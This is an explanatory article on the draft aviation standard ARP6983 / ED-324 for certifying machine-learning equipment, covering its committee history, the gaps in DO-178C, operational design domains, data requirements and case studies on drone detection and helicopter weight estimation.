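# SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324: the draft aviation standard for certifying machine learning

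## Why existing aviation standards did not fit machine learning, 2019 to 2021

ARP6983 / ED-324 is a draft technical standard for aircraft and air traffic equipment that contains machine learning, a kind of software whose behaviour comes from example data instead of written rules. It sets out how a company should develop such equipment, and what evidence to keep, so that an aviation regulator can approve it. It has two numbers because SAE International, an engineering association based in the United States, and EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, are producing it together. SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 write it as one joint committee. EUROCAE's web page *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft in late October 2026.

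Aviation's existing standards for software and electronics were based on the assumption that a person decides what a program should do and writes it down, first as requirements and then as code. Between 2019 and 2021, the joint committee worked out how much of the approval system depends on that assumption.

### How regulators approve equipment

The European rules for onboard systems are general. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) summarise them as requiring that a system should safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. Regulators accept certain industry standards as a means of compliance, or a way to show that a product meets the legal requirement, so that manufacturers don't have to argue each case from scratch.

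Nobody can test every state of a complex program, so regulators also rely on development assurance, the confidence that comes from controlling and checking how people built it. The process starts with a hazard assessment, in which engineers list the aircraft's functions and grade how severe the effects would be if each one failed. The grade sets the assurance level, which determines how rigorous development must be. Engineers then refine the requirements for the whole system into requirements for individual pieces of software and hardware, and programmers write code to meet the most detailed of these. At the stricter levels, every requirement must lead to some code and every line of code must lead back to a requirement.

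Each stage has its own document. ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft systems, including how requirements pass down from one level to the next. ARP4761 gives the safety-assessment methods for determining how severe a failure would be. DO-178C covers airborne software, and DO-254 covers airborne electronic hardware. For air traffic systems on the ground, DO-278A and ED-153 cover software, while EU regulation 2017/373 takes the place of ARP4754 at system level.

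DO-178C has five assurance levels. The examples below are illustrative, because the hazard assessment for each aircraft determines an item's actual level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Flight-control computers move an airliner's elevator the wrong way |
| B | Hazardous | One pilot's main display shows a false bank angle |
| C | Major | The crew lose all radio contact |
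| D | Minor | An advisory tool suggests a wasteful cruising altitude |
| E | No safety effect | The seat-back films stop |

The level D example comes from a real Collins Aerospace product, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that the network is level D because it only advises and the pilot always decides. Ground software has parallel scales. In DO-278A, for example, the top level is AL 1, which AIA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation* matches to software whose failure could be catastrophic for an aircraft.

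### What a trained model is

The joint committee began with supervised learning, the most familiar form of machine learning. Developers collect examples and label each with the right answer, for instance marking a photograph "runway" or "no runway". They choose a general formula, such as a neural network, that turns an image into an answer. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, also known as weights in a neural network. A large network has millions of them.

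*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) represents the training examples as pairs (xᵢ, uᵢ) of input and correct answer, and the model as a function h_θ, where θ stands for all its parameters. Training is the search for a θ that brings h_θ(xᵢ) close to uᵢ across the examples. An algorithm compares the model's answers with the correct ones, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A model is frozen if training ends before the equipment enters service and the parameters never change afterwards. Inference is running the trained model on a new image, for example in flight.

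Delseny and colleagues list three errors that come with this procedure. The chosen formula may be unable to express the true relationship. The examples are only a sample of what the camera will see, so the formula that best fits them differs from the one that would best fit everything. The search may also stop before it finds the best fit to the examples. A reviewer reading the code would find none of these errors, because none is a programming mistake.

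A frozen machine learning model gives the same answer for the same image, apart from small differences between computers. Chance enters earlier, when developers sample the data and train the model. EUROCAE wrote in 2019 of the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems, and Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic. These loose descriptions are easy to misread as claims about frozen models, whose outputs, as Bezzecchi and colleagues rightly insist, are "neither random nor unpredictable". The old standards lack a way to explain why a model gives a particular answer.

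### Where the tracing breaks

A conventional altitude alert might be required to sound a tone when the aircraft is more than 200 feet from the altitude the crew selected. The programmer writes a line that subtracts one altitude from the other and sounds the tone if the difference exceeds 200. A reviewer can match the 200 in the code to the 200 in the requirement, and a tester tries 199 feet and 201 feet. If a stray instruction silences the tone near the ground, the reviewer finds a line that matches no requirement.

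For a classifier that detects runways in camera images, the difficulty starts with writing the requirement. Vidot and colleagues point out that no text could describe every way a runway may look, given the weather, the light and the quirks of the sensor. Developers instead use a very large set of images to complete the specification. They then have to describe the conditions in which the detector is supposed to work and show that the images represent those conditions properly. They also need a statement of what the function should do that is separate from the data, because if the images are the specification, there is nothing to compare them with to show that they are wrong.

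Training then uses the images to set the model's parameters. One parameter might have the value −0.0172, which no requirement specified and no engineer chose. It affects the model's output for runways at noon, runways in fog and car parks that resemble runways, always in combination with all the other parameters. The surrounding code is easy to trace because it only multiplies and adds, but the parameters determine the model's behaviour. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) concludes that such a model cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C.

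The checks on testing fail for a related reason. Under DO-178C, developers measure how much of the code's structure their tests exercise, because code that no requirement-based test reaches may do something the requirements don't call for. In the altitude alert, the stray instruction near the ground would show up as an untested branch. A typical neural network has hardly any branches, and every image passes through the same arithmetic. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered all of the code. A developer could therefore reach full coverage with one image without knowing whether the detector mistakes motorways for runways.

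Dmitriev and colleagues considered two ways to apply the existing standards to machine learning. One uses DO-178C's provision for data files that control how a program behaves, such as configuration tables. A file of model weights is somewhat similar, but the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from its contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues judge impossible for a large model.

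Their second route works at level D. They train the network as part of system design and give the finished model to the software team as a set of low-level requirements, the most detailed kind. The programmers implement the arithmetic, and their code traces to the model. The model still does not trace to the runway requirement, but DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so the standard does not require that trace. This is a good argument for a low-risk advisory tool, but it does not extend to level C, where those objectives apply, because this route does not make the network any easier to understand.

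In a 2020 Aviation Week opinion piece, *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, Mark Roboff, then chair of G-34, suggested assessing AI systems much as examiners assess pilots. Examiners rely on ground school and a check ride, not on inspecting the pilot's brain. Roboff compared ground school to the question of whether training data represent the real world, and the check ride to the simulators and tests that verify performance. The comparison identifies the right two things to examine, but it is weaker as a case for trusting the result. An examiner who sees a pilot handle one crosswind can assume a good deal about how that pilot will handle another, while a developer has to establish this for a network.

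### The joint committee and its Statement of Concerns

Both organisations announced their groups on 19 June 2019, with SAE timing its announcement to the Paris air show. According to SAE International (2019), the idea followed an expert panel at its standards summit the previous October. EUROCAE gave WG-114 six months for its first task, a report on where current standards fell short (*New working group*, 2019). Olivio (2024) recalls in *AI in aviation* that the European group held its kick-off meeting at the end of August 2019 and that the first joint plenary followed in March 2020.

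By February 2021 the joint committee had more than 500 engineers as members. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a keynote by three leading members, lists participants from aircraft and engine manufacturers, equipment suppliers, airlines and research bodies such as NASA. It also lists the regulators: the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and their Canadian and Brazilian counterparts. Fewer people worked on the draft at any one time. SAE Update (2024) reports that about 40 people attended in person and more than 100 joined online for a plenary in December 2023. The regulators' presence matters more than the headcount because they must later accept the standard.

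The report was planned to take six months but took 22. SAE issued it on 30 April 2021 as AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns*, and EUROCAE announced its own edition, ER-022, five days later. According to SAE's catalogue entry, the committee could not offer a means of compliance until it understood "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". EASA had asked a similar question a year earlier in a joint study with Daedalean, a company developing neural networks for aircraft.

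The committee reviewed the airborne and ground standards for systems, safety assessment, software and hardware. It found that their methods do not suit designs specified through data, or the statistical uncertainty of such designs. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the fullest public account of the gaps. Machine learning makes it difficult to capture requirements, trace them and set out the design explicitly. The existing standards offer no way to judge whether training data are complete, correct and representative, although gaps in the data can cause unintended behaviour that ordinary verification is poor at catching. Designers and users may also be unable to explain a model's output. Finally, engineers describe a model's performance in probabilities but must connect the model to conventional aircraft systems designed around definite responses.

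Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reported that the committee found existing standards inadequate for safety-critical AI and concluded that the industry would have to develop new means of compliance. EASA and the FAA both endorsed the concerns, even though they later chose rather different strategies for approving AI.

According to AIN (2021), the report contains a survey of AI techniques, an assessment of existing standards, a set of possible uses in the air and on the ground, and a staged proposal for a future standard. The gaps in existing standards imply that the new one had to supply ways to specify and check data, evidence that a model stays reliable when its inputs vary, explanations suited to the people who need them, and system-level protection for cases where the model is still wrong. In their keynote, Gabreau and colleagues explained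 how the committee planned to develop specific objectives. Members would list the ways an error could enter each step of machine-learning development and work out the worst credible effect of each on the model. Where that effect threatened safety, they would write an objective to prevent or detect the error, graded by assurance level. The first issue would cover only models trained before they enter service. The committee set a target of 2022 for it and missed that target by years.

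### An addition to the existing standards

The committee chose to add a layer and leave the existing standards in force. Most of a system that contains a neural network is still conventional, including the operating system, drivers and displays, and DO-178C still works for those parts. The hazard assessment still starts from the effects of a function's failure, regardless of the technology that performs the function. The new standard therefore sits between the system level and the level of individual software and hardware items, as the keynote's diagram shows. DO-331, the supplement for software developed from hand-designed models, provided a precedent. The new layer covers the "ML constituent", meaning the model or models plus the data processing they need, and passes requirements on to DO-178C and DO-254 for implementation.

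Vidot and colleagues expected no change to the European regulation for models trained offline, because its requirement that a system safely perform its intended function also applies to neural networks. However, there was no accepted way to demonstrate that a neural network met this requirement.

Without a standard that fits machine learning, each applicant has to negotiate with the regulator. In the United States, the FAA and the company use an Issue Paper to settle how a novel feature will meet the rules. Collins went through this process for its cruising-altitude tool, first sending the FAA a white paper on the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. EASA uses special conditions and similar case-by-case instruments. A company that wants to sell in both the United States and Europe may have to do much of the work twice.

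The FAA accepts DO-178C through an advisory circular and EASA accepts it through its own published guidance, so an applicant can use one body of evidence for both. ARP6983 / ED-324 would need the same endorsements, because publication by SAE and EUROCAE does not give a standard regulatory standing. If the regulators endorsed it, an applicant would still have to convince them that its evidence met the objectives, but would no longer have to devise those objectives with them first.

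## The life cycle drafted from 2021 to 2024: requirements, operating conditions and data

After listing the gaps, the joint committee divided the drafting among seven subgroups in 2021. They covered use cases, data, model design, implementation, system safety, later changes to a system, and supporting processes such as configuration management. The same year, members published an outline of a machine learning life cycle. It let companies choose their tools, type of model and order of work, as long as they achieved the required results.

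In *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022) presented the life cycle as the core of the future standard and compared it with existing guidance. The documents they reviewed included EASA's concept paper, the white paper by Delseny and colleagues, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. They scored each document by how much it covered of the committee's own list of learning assurance objectives, which are the results a developer must show for a model's data, training and evaluation. Only three scored above 50%.

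This is decent evidence that the committee could not simply adopt another group's guidance. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of the other documents, because a guide for road vehicles, for example, loses points for omitting something that only the aviation committee wanted and gains none for covering something the committee left out.

At that time the draft's SAE number was AS6983, and a working copy from February 2023 still had it. Later that year, Monzon Diaz used the present number, ARP6983, in *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation*. AS stands for Aerospace Standard and ARP for Aerospace Recommended Practice, SAE's category for guidance on how engineers should work. The change did not rule out regulators accepting ARP6983 as a means of compliance, although the new name sounds weaker. ARP4754 and ARP4761 are in the same category,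 and regulators accept ARP4761 as a means of compliance with system safety rules, according to a glossary by The Air Current.

The text had reached draft 5B by December 2023, when the committee held its 24th plenary in São José dos Campos, Brazil. According to SAE Update, members had spent the previous few years resolving conflicting views and now wanted issue 1 to be a "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the smallest version that customers can use. They also compared the draft's objectives with those in EASA's second concept paper. Without that work, a company could have had to meet two different sets of objectives.

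### From system requirements to integrated equipment

The main steps changed little between the 2021 outline and the later account by Bezzecchi and colleagues. In simplified form, they are:

1. Systems engineers define the function, assess its hazards, set its assurance level and describe the environment in which it must work.
2. They allocate part of the function to an ML constituent. Its developers write its requirements, set out its architecture and refine the description of the environment into an operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions under which the constituent should work.
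3. Developers derive requirements for the data. They then collect, label and prepare the data and split them into training, validation and test sets.
4. They choose a type of model, train it and optimise it.
5. They verify the trained model with the test set and describe it precisely enough for other engineers to build it.
6. Software and hardware engineers implement the model and its data processing under DO-178C and DO-254, and the team checks that the model still performs as it did after training.
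7. Engineers integrate the constituent into the equipment and test the whole against the system requirements.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the whole system to the detailed design of its parts. The right arm runs up from tests of the parts to a test of the whole system, so each test sits opposite the requirement it checks.

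The committee's life cycle is shaped like a W, or two Vs joined together. Steps 2 to 5 form the first V, which runs from the constituent's requirements down to data and training and back up to a verified model. Steps 6 and 7 form the second, which runs down to code and circuits and back up to tested equipment. EASA and Daedalean (2021) trace the shape to their joint study of 2020. Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues, in *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, call the two Vs the learning phase and the inference phase.

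The W is useful because developers verify the trained model at its middle peak, before anyone implements it. This separates bad data and poor training from programming mistakes. If developers tested only the finished equipment, they would have trouble telling which of these had caused a failure.

### The ML constituent

The ML constituent includes data processing as well as models because an error in preparing a model's inputs or interpreting its outputs can make the result wrong even when the model works correctly. The models and data processing are together "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes", according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides based on Draft 7.

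A constituent can take two forms. In category 1, it contains items, which are pieces of software or hardware that each have their own requirements and are developed separately under DO-178C or DO-254. One item might prepare camera images on an ordinary processor while another runs the network on a graphics chip. In category 2, the constituent is part of an item, such as a small network inside a larger, otherwise conventional program. The definition current in 2024 described a constituent as a set of hardware or software items, which fits category 1 better than category 2.

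*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) applied part of an interim draft to an industrial project, a ground system that watches for drones entering sensitive areas. A radar scans out to 5 kilometres but classifies small objects poorly, so a camera must confirm whether an object is a drone, a bird or something else. The constituent has three parts. The first converts the camera image to the network's input format, the second is the network, which finds and classifies objects, and the third works out where an intruder is.

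### Refining the operating conditions

An ODD consists of parameters, their permitted values and, where it matters, how often each value occurs. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sets out the committee's approach to writing one. Some parameters describe the environment, such as temperature or dust. Others describe how the aircraft is operating, such as its altitude, or the health of the system, such as whether it must cope with a failed sensor.

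Engineers first define the operating conditions for the whole product, then allocate them to each layer, as they do with other requirements. The system, the constituent and each model inside it therefore have their own operational design domains (ODDs), which need not match. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, a constituent used during take-off covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few data on take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the model's ODD starts at zero feet. The constituent must detect lower altitudes and keep those inputs from reaching the model, for instance by switching to another function.

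For the drone detector, Belcaid and colleagues began with scenarios from domain experts. In one, on a clear winter afternoon in Europe, a drone half a metre wide approaches in a straight line from 450 metres away at one metre per second, with the sun in view. They turned such scenarios into constraints on the system, and then turned those into constraints on the images that reach the constituent. The published examples include:

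| ODD | Parameter | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| System | Type of intruder | Drones with two or four rotors |
| System | Size of intruder | 0.5 to 1 metre |
| System | Surroundings | Urban, suburban or countryside |
| System | Time of day | 6 am to 10 pm |
| System | Lighting | Sunny to slightly cloudy |
| Constituent | Size of object in the image | 20 to 400 pixels, with 95% between 20 and 100 |
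| Constituent | Position of object in the image | Evenly spread along both axes |
| Constituent | Background pattern | Main wavelengths longer than 20 pixels |
| Constituent | Mean brightness | Within a set range |

Belcaid and colleagues give the object sizes in square pixels, but they later check them against boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, so the figures are evidently side lengths.

The constituent's parameters are practical because a developer can compute them for every image in a dataset. A program can calculate mean brightness, whereas "slightly cloudy" is a matter of opinion. But somebody has to justify the translation from operating conditions to parameters. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which follows the draft for a runway detector, makes this point about weather. A requirement to work in mist and in bright sun becomes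 a range of contrast and brightness, and the distribution within that range may differ between Toulouse and Montreal.

They also tell developers to look for parameters that depend on one another. The drone example needs this check because its operating hours run until 10 pm, but its lighting range covers only sunny to slightly cloudy conditions. A European winter evening falls within those hours but outside that lighting range. The published constraints are only a selection, so the complete ODD may resolve the conflict.

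Refinement also leads to changes at the system level. Cappi and colleagues realised that a plain object detector could not tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so they restricted the ODD to approaches with a single candidate runway, fully visible in the image. The system's designers would have to accept this restriction or work around it. The researchers later found that their image generator, Google Earth Studio, could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights, so they also limited the ODD to clear daylight. They dropped that limit after adding Microsoft Flight Simulator as an image source.

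### Edge cases, outliers and missing parameters

Kaakai and colleagues classify data by their relation to the ODD. The examples below use the take-off model, whose ODD covers speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from sea level to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct and inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
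| Corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | An error that puts a value inside the ODD | The same point, recorded as 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because the ODD lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in air warmer than the training data covered |

The model has to give correct answers for nominal data, edge cases and any corner case that can occur. An aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet is at a corner of the ODD, but this case cannot occur because no runway is that high, so Kaakai and colleagues treat it as an outlier.

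The constituent or the surrounding system should stop outliers from reaching the model. Developers should also study outliers, because they may show that the ODD is too narrow. For example, heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the product is meant to serve these aircraft, the ODD is wrong to exclude those speeds.

Novelties are more troubling. A monitor could detect the warm-air case only by measuring temperature, but developers who knew that temperature mattered would already have made it a parameter. A monitor can sometimes catch a novelty's effect, when the model's output leaves its permitted range. Otherwise, developers must rely on a thorough search for parameters before training. According to Kaakai and colleagues, aviation standards in 2023 had no rigorous process for developing a constituent's ODD and verifying that data cover it.

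Belcaid and colleagues use the terms more loosely. Their edge case, which they want in the training and test data, is a drone painted green to blend in with grass. This combination is rare and difficult but not necessarily at the limit of any parameter. Their outliers are distant aeroplanes and helicopters, which can look like drones. They propose to make these rare by forbidding installation of the detector near airports. That would help, but aircraft also fly far from airports, and the detector will still produce an answer when one appears. Under the scheme in the table, the system would also need a way to recognise these inputs.

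### Collecting, checking and splitting the data

With the ODD in place, developers can write requirements for the data. Cappi and colleagues work with four of them:

- **Source suitability:** the source can provide data fit for the task. Synthetic runway images, for instance, need comparison with what a real camera records.
- **Completeness:** the data cover the ODD.
- **Representativeness:** the data span the full range of every parameter, and each parameter's distribution matches the specified one.
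- **Accuracy:** the data and their labels are faithful to reality and unambiguous.

The draft that Cappi and colleagues followed also called for tracing in both directions between the ODD and the datasets. This exposes operating conditions that have no data, and data that belong to no operating condition. It also lets a reviewer connect a requirement to the images used to train the network, which restores part of the traceability lost with machine learning.

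Belcaid and colleagues assembled their first dataset from public and private sources and compared it with the constituent's ODD. The object sizes met the ODD's requirements, since almost 95% of the boxes around objects were smaller than 100 by 100 pixels. The positions fell far short of the even spread the ODD called for, with 70% of the objects in a very narrow area at the centre of the image. A network trained on these images could learn to associate drones with the centre and miss one entering from the side, which is when an early warning is most valuable.

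In service, the radar would normally point the camera towards the object, which would put many drones near the centre, but Belcaid and colleagues considered the radar too unreliable to assume this. Under a different assumption about the radar, the same 70% might have been acceptable, so the validity of a finding of bias depends on the accuracy of the ODD.

They used data augmentation, which creates new images by altering existing ones, instead of filming more drones. Filming would have meant acquiring many models and programming each to fly many kinds of intrusion, and a hundred frames of one flight would have counted as only one intrusion because the frames depend on one another. Their program surrounded each image with background to make a larger picture, then cut out a random 640-by-640-pixel window that still contained the drone. This moved the drone away from the centre without changing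 its size, and the program recorded its new coordinates. Other images combined four smaller ones in a mosaic, with slight changes in brightness and geometry. Rotations and reflections added new drone attitudes. Some images contained no drone, and others had up to four.

Augmentation more than tripled the size of the dataset and spread the objects evenly, which fixed the fault that the comparison had found. It could not add types of drone that nobody had photographed, and the larger dataset did not contain three times as much independent evidence. Cappi and colleagues raise a similar concern about generating thousands of images of one runway. The images may be so alike that the model fits them too closely and does worse elsewhere.

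The last step is to split the data into training, validation and test sets. Developers use the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the validation set to choose settings such as the number of layers. They keep the test set for verification and normally do not use it to build or tune the model. The name "validation set" is confusing because the committee uses "validation" to mean checking that requirements are correct and complete.

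Each set has to comply with the ODD, and the test set also has to be independent enough to reveal whether a model has just memorised its examples. Belcaid and colleagues split their data after augmentation and mention no rule for keeping all versions of a photograph in the same set. Without such a rule, the detector could be tested on slightly shifted copies of photographs used in training. Splitting the original photographs before augmentation would avoid this.

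Cappi and colleagues found that runway positions and sizes had similar distributions in their training and test images. However, runways in the test set's real footage appeared slightly towards the bottom right, apparently because of where cameras sit in a cockpit. They also found few images in which the runway looked large, which could cause bias when the aircraft is close to landing.

### The drone detector in operation

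The detector had to classify objects with at least 90% accuracy in the two nearer zones and 80% in the farthest. False alarms and missed drones each had to stay below 20%, and detection could take no more than 50 milliseconds on the chosen computer, an Nvidia Xavier AGX. Belcaid and colleagues tried two well-known networks, the two-stage Faster R-CNN and the single-stage YOLOv3. The two were about equally accurate, but Faster R-CNN was too slow, so they chose a light version of YOLOv3.

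Shrinking a whole camera frame to the network's input size would have erased detail from distant drones, so for the farthest zone they cut the frame into eight overlapping tiles and ran the network on each. The overlap matters because such networks detect objects poorly near the edge of an image. Drones in the nearer zones look bigger, so three larger tiles were enough, even though these had to be shrunk.

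The computer's ordinary processor was too slow. The network took 26 milliseconds on the graphics processor, then 20 after Belcaid and colleagues substituted a kind of layer that needs less computation, and 15 after they reduced the numerical precision. They report that the detector met its 50-millisecond limit, but the first two figures are for a single tile, and the third appears to be as well. Processing eight tiles in succession at 15 milliseconds each would take 120 milliseconds, and processing them in batches did not help, so it is unclear how the limit applies to a full frame.

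These fast versions also relied on a closed Nvidia library, which made it hard to trace the running code back to the model. Belcaid and colleagues wrote their own replacement for the library's matrix multiplication. It was slower but, by their account, fast enough, though the tracing still stopped at Nvidia's drivers.

Despite the paper's title, nobody certified the detector. It is a ground system that guards a site, and Belcaid and colleagues did not take it through an aviation approval or assign it an assurance level. They publish no measured accuracy, false alarm rate or miss rate, so readers cannot tell how much the corrected dataset improved detection. They call their process partial and leave a more complete ODD, a way to detect conditions outside it, and system-level monitoring for later work. They expect an independent backup without machine learning to be hard to find, because the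 task depends heavily on interpreting images.

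## From trained model to verified equipment: the methods worked out by 2025

After preparing the data, developers set limits on the model's errors, train the model and test whether it stays within those limits. Software and hardware engineers then rebuild it for the equipment's computer. Because the draft does not prescribe methods, much of the practical detail comes from engineers who have tried to apply it.

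In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues took two machine learning models for helicopters from training to an embedded processor. One estimates the aircraft's weight from 20 measurements, each taken at 16 successive moments. The other estimates the loads on the aircraft.

### Training and testing the model

A requirement for conventional software usually gives the right output for a given input. Requirements for a model limit its errors across many inputs instead. The designer of the weight estimator set eight limits, and the trained model met all of them on 4,288 test samples. Four of the eight were:

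| Measure | Trained model | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.55 | At most 1.0 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.053 | At most 0.07 |
| Bias (average error, counting direction) | −0.017 | At most 0.03 either way |
| R² (share of the variation that the model explains) | 0.841 | At least 0.83 |

The designer needs several error measures because each can miss a fault. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in the bias. The mean absolute error can be low even when one estimate among thousands is badly wrong. The largest error reveals that estimate, but only if the test set contains the input that causes it.

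Once the requirements are written, developers choose the type and size of model. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained networks for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, repeating the training five times for each combination of settings. Networks with three to five hidden layers (those between input and output) and 50 to 100 nodes per layer did best. Wider layers barely changed the typical result but made results vary much more between training runs, so a developer who trained a wide network only once would not know whether its performance was typical.

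Developers then run the chosen model on the test set, mainly to find out how well it generalises, meaning how well it performs on inputs it did not see in training. In its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to quantify this. Statistical theory can set limits on the error in advance, but Christensen and colleagues point out that EASA acknowledges these limits are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Most of the evidence therefore comes from test data and applies only to the conditions those data represent.

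Developers also check stability and robustness. A stable model's output changes only slightly when its input changes slightly, for instance because of sensor noise. A robust model keeps performing in adverse conditions, such as at the limits of its ODD. Developers can test both by disturbing the test inputs and measuring the errors again, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible disturbances.

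### The written model description

Engineers train the model in a software framework such as PyTorch or Keras. These frameworks change often and usually run on computers quite unlike those in an aircraft. The draft therefore calls for an ML Model Description, an unambiguous specification that engineers can implement without the framework. It describes the model as a graph in which each node is an operation, such as multiplying by a matrix of weights, and the connections show where each result goes next. It includes the final parameters but leaves out anything needed only for training.

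Valot and colleagues based their descriptions on ONNX, a common file format for exchanging models. ONNX was a convenient starting point but not a complete specification. For example, it can record that a number is an 8-bit integer, but it doesn't define what happens when a program adds 1 to 127, the largest value an 8-bit integer can hold. One program might return −128 and another 127. A working group called SONNX has started on a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related uses.

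Valot and colleagues also had to alter the exported models manually before code generators could process them. None of the open-source generators they considered supported the weight estimator's main operation, so they rebuilt that model by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software. Any of these changes could have altered what the model computes.

### Semantics preservation

Semantics preservation means that the deployed code computes what the trained model computes. The strictest test would require outputs identical to the last bit, but computer arithmetic makes this hard.

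A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. Just below and above 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are eight apart, so a computer rounds 99,999,999 to 100,000,000. The order of the additions then changes the answer:

- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

A neural network adds up long lists of products, and a graphics processor may add them in a different order from a flight computer. Some processors multiply and add in one step, which rounds once instead of twice. The compiler can also change a result by moving a number from a high-precision register to ordinary memory. Engineers would have to control all of this to get identical outputs.

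Valot and colleagues instead let the deployed model differ slightly, as long as it still meets the original requirements. Take the limit on the largest error. If f(x) is the true weight for input x, f₁(x) the trained model's estimate and f₂(x) the deployed model's estimate, then:

|f(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f₁(x)| + |f₁(x) − f₂(x)|

The trained model's largest error was 0.55 and the limit was 1.0, so the deployed model could differ from the trained model by about 0.44 (the published figures are rounded) and still comply. Valot and colleagues made a similar calculation for each measure and kept the smallest margin, 0.008, which came from R². The implementation team can check the deployed model without knowing the true weights, by confirming that its estimates never differ from the trained model's by more than this margin.

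| Version of the weight estimator | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers, server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point, server | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 (a less precise 16-bit format), server | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers, server | 0.02 | No |

The embedded version's largest difference was more than 10,000 times smaller than the margin. The loads model did equally well on the same processor.

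However, the margin of 0.008 is too large. The formula for R² uses the bias, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. In the worst case, the implementation could shift every estimate further in the direction of its existing error, so a guaranteed limit has to use the mean absolute error. This reduces the margin to about 0.003 (author's calculation). The embedded version still passes easily, but the 16-bit floating-point version becomes borderline.

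The comparison also covers only the inputs in the test set. Valot and colleagues suggest that later work could prove the margin for other inputs or limit the probability of exceeding it. Classifiers need particular care because a tiny difference can change the answer. If a network scores "runway" at 2.001 and "road" at 2.000, lowering the "runway" score by 0.002 changes the answer to "road".

### Verification on the target hardware

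Engineers implement the description under DO-178C or DO-254, but they cannot tell from checks on individual items whether the implemented model is faithful to the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore place that comparison after the items are integrated. This matters most when a model is split between an ordinary processor and an accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks.

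*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes a new compiler for an accelerator that runs on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure. The original compiler, TVM, transforms a model so many times that the result is hard to trace back to the model's description. The new one works in simple stages and saves the output of each for inspection. The researchers used it to compile LeNet-5, a small image classifier, and ran the result on simulators of the accelerator.

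This is encouraging for traceability, but LeNet-5 is tiny by modern standards. The accelerator also uses 8-bit inputs and weights and reduces its 32-bit results to 8 bits, so a model trained in 32-bit floating point would probably use far more of its error margin on the accelerator than the helicopter models did on their processor.

### What formal methods can prove

Tests on samples cannot rule out what Cofer (2023) calls unintended behaviour, which training may introduce without anyone noticing. Formal methods use mathematical proof to cover every input in a range. For instance, a tool might prove that a collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is within a certain distance. In a March 2025 video, EUROCAE said the draft included the use of formal methods. EASA and Collins Aerospace examined them as part of learning assurance in *IPC Project ForMuLA*.

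Collision avoidance became the usual test case because its networks are small. ACAS Xu, a system for uncrewed aircraft, looks up its advice in a table too large for current avionics, so researchers trained networks to approximate the table. Reluplex, an early tool, proved ten properties of these networks, but Christensen and colleagues note that the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size.

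Even the small networks can be difficult to verify. The standard benchmark networks have five inputs and 300 neurons each. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) compares three ways to calculate how likely these networks are to break a safety rule. One ran out of time on every benchmark, while the other two produced usable limits on the probability.

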